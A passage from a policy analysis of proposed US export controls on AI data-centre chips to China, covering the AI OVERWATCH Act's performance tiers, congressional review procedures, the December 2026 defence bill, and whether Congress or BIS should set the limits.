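The restricted limits separate today's products quite precisely. The TPP limit is just above the MI325X, and the density limit of 21 is just above the H200 (19.4). The clause on new products is meant to stop makers from designing chips to fit just under the limits. A maker that releases a chip with a TPP of 5,000 in 2027 cannot sell it to China at all, while BIS could still license the H200, which is three times as fast. This is odd, but it removes the incentive to redesign chips more completely than any limit BIS has tried. It would also prevent American companies from ever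 replacing an old export product with a cheaper or more efficient one of the same strength.

The clause leaves out memory. A new version of the H20 with the same TPP and density would be a covered chip, and BIS could license it no matter how fast its memory was. The H20's designers took advantage of the same omission in 2023.

Both tiers exclude ordinary processors and chips that are neither designed nor marketed for data centres. The data-centre test excludes the RTX 5090 but not the Xeon 6980P, which Intel designed for servers, so ordinary processors need a separate exclusion. The drafters added that exclusion later. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2025), the version introduced in December 2025, did not include it and had only one tier.

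BIS would have to send the application and proposed licence for a covered chip to two committees at least 30 days before approving the licence. It would also have to certify that the buyer does not support the military, intelligence or surveillance work of a country of concern, and that the sale does not harm American supply or the American lead in total computing power. This wording is less strict than the December 2025 version, which would have required BIS to certify that there was enough supply to meet all American demand. Officials could not honestly have certified that during a shortage.

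Congress could block a sale by joint resolution during the 30 days, though the president could veto the resolution. Khawam notes that Congress has had the same power over arms sales for 50 years and that members have introduced about 300 such resolutions, none of which stopped a sale. The procedure is useful mainly for publicity and delay. The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), introduced in April, kept the waiting period but had no clause on joint resolutions.

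Mast's text would also cancel existing licences for covered chips and freeze new ones until two weeks after the Secretary of Commerce sent Congress a national AI strategy. It sets no deadline for the strategy, so the freeze would have no fixed end date.

BIS could not change either tier's limits until 24 months after the strategy arrived. It would then need a majority vote of an interagency committee, consultation with Congress and a finding of no adverse impact on national security. But the covered tier includes anything in 3A090, and the bill does not stop BIS from adding chips to that entry, so during the 24 months BIS could in effect expand the covered tier but not narrow it.

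### The defence bill on 9 December 2026

The bill that carries these provisions was not yet law on 9 December 2026. The House passed its own version on 22 July by 216 votes to 212. *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (Lee, 2026) reports that most Democrats opposed the House version because of the war in Iran, and that Senate Democrats had blocked the Senate's version the week before for the same reason. The chip provisions themselves have support in both parties. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the AI OVERWATCH Act in January by 42 votes to 2.

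Negotiators then worked out a joint text, which the leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released on 8 December. *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (The Business Times, 2026) reported the next day that the House's final version included the AI OVERWATCH Act, the Chip Security Act and the Match Act, and that Congress was on track to pass it within days. The Match Act, which covers chipmaking equipment, would give partner countries 150 days to align their own controls, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026).

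The negotiated version of the AI OVERWATCH Act differs from Mast's. Banks describes a ban of at least 18 months on the most advanced chips, while the June text had no end date. Before licensing weaker chips, the Commerce Department would have to certify that the sales would not reduce American supply, divert foundry capacity, breach existing controls on users or help unauthorised parties gain remote access. The negotiated version would still forbid blanket approvals.

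Banks presents all this as writing President Trump's existing policy into law. That is accurate for Blackwell chips, which BIS already keeps from China. The description fits the extra conditions on the H200 less well. The June text would have cancelled every H200 licence that BIS had granted.

### Safeguards against creep

The 18-month ban resembles a sunset clause, under which a provision lapses on a set date unless somebody renews it. If the president signs the bill in December, the ban will last until at least June 2028, by which time the best data-centre chip may be twice as fast as today's. With a fixed end date, officials have to justify the ban again to extend it, Chinese buyers know how long they would have to wait, and Nvidia knows when to start lobbying. These effects are weaker here because 18 months is a minimum, so the ban doesn't have to end then.

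Sunset clauses would be most useful on controls meant to prevent evasion, because the reason for those controls depends on another rule that may change. For example, the control on renting H200s to Chinese firms abroad could expire whenever BIS relaxed its limits on direct sales of the same chip. To renew it, BIS would have to explain why renting the chip was more dangerous than owning it.

Scheduled revision serves a similar purpose for numerical limits, provided that officials keep to the schedule. The advisers of the 1990s wanted a yearly recalculation, but the government left the limit unchanged for more than three years. Under Mast's amendment, BIS would have to wait at least two years before revising the limit. At the recent rate of progress, the best chip's speed grows about 2.6-fold in two years, so the ceiling of 21,000 would fall from 38 per cent of the best chip's TPP to about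 14 per cent. A limit that had restricted only frontier chips would then restrict mid-range chips too, without a vote or an announcement.

A rule that removes old items would prevent some of this. For example, BIS could stop controlling any chip with less than a tenth of the best chip's TPP. The A100, which dates from 2020, has 9 per cent of the B300's TPP and still needs a full licence for China. The objection is that buyers could make up for weaker chips by buying more of them, since 100,000 A100s have as much TPP as 31,500 H100s. Moving old chips to a lighter licence instead would mostly address this, because BIS would still learn of a large order and could stop it.

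BIS already has a lighter licence of this kind, the exception that requires 25 days' notice, but the bill would narrow it. Some data-centre chips with a TPP between 1,600 and 4,800 now qualify, but under the bill they appear to need an individual licence, with certifications to Congress, because they would be covered chips. A company selling a few modest chips to a Chinese hospital would face the same procedure as one selling 50,000 H200s. The bill would be less strict for American cloud companies, which could ship covered chips to most other countries without a licence if they meet security standards, keep most of their computing in the United States and have little Chinese ownership.

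Exclusions have the best record so far. They need no forecast and do not become outdated as chips improve, and the bill's two exclusions would remove almost all the products that crossed the limits by accident. But they would not shorten BIS's own list, so an RTX 5090, for example, would be outside the statute and still in 3A090. The data-centre exclusion would also let buyers build clusters from thousands of gaming cards, which is tolerable as long as such clusters remain a poor way to train large models.

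Publishing reasons would be easiest for the government, but it is what the government has done worst. It never published the limits of April 2025 or explained why Brazil is on the November 2026 country list. The bill would require BIS to send the analysis behind each licence to congressional committees, but not to the public, and it contains no reasons for its own numbers. If the reason for an entry isn't stated, nobody can tell when that reason no longer applies. BIS could publish one sentence for each limit, stating the activity it is meant to prevent and the product used to set its level, without revealing any intelligence.

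### Limits in law or limits set by the agency

The best argument for putting limits in law is the government's reversal over the H20 in 2025, which a statute would have made much harder. Companies could rely on a statute when planning, and a president could not trade it away in talks with Beijing. Khawam adds that the Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate foreign commerce, and that agencies control exports only because Congress has delegated that authority to them. Sacks has endorsed the opposing view, that the bill is an attack on the president's authority.

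The best argument for having the agency set the limit is Congress's record of setting such limits itself. Congress took 14 years to let the president undo its decision on commercial satellites, and its six-month wait for changes to the computer limit left new desktops classed as supercomputers. The AI OVERWATCH Act has also needed quick revisions. The December 2025 version named Venezuela "under the regime of Nicolas Maduro Moros" as a country of concern. The Senate's version, four months later, did not name it, and by then the drafters had also added a second tier, excluded ordinary processors and lengthened the freeze on changes from 18 months to 24. If the first version had passed, these changes would have required another law.

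An agency is not always quicker, however. BIS left its 2009 opinion on renting in place for 17 years, and the text of the Diffusion Rule was still in the regulations 18 months after BIS disowned it. BIS also has too few experienced staff to revise a technical rule often.

A statute could divide the work between Congress and BIS according to what each does well. Congress is well placed to settle what the controls are for, which classes of product are exempt, and when BIS must review its limits and publish its reasons. Those choices should last for years. BIS should be able to change the limits themselves after a short notice period, since a TPP ceiling set 0.4 per cent above one company's chip will not last that long. If members of Congress mainly fear sudden loosening, they can apply the longer delay only to loosening. BIS could then tighten a limit immediately for six months, but would have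 to publish a rule to keep it longer.
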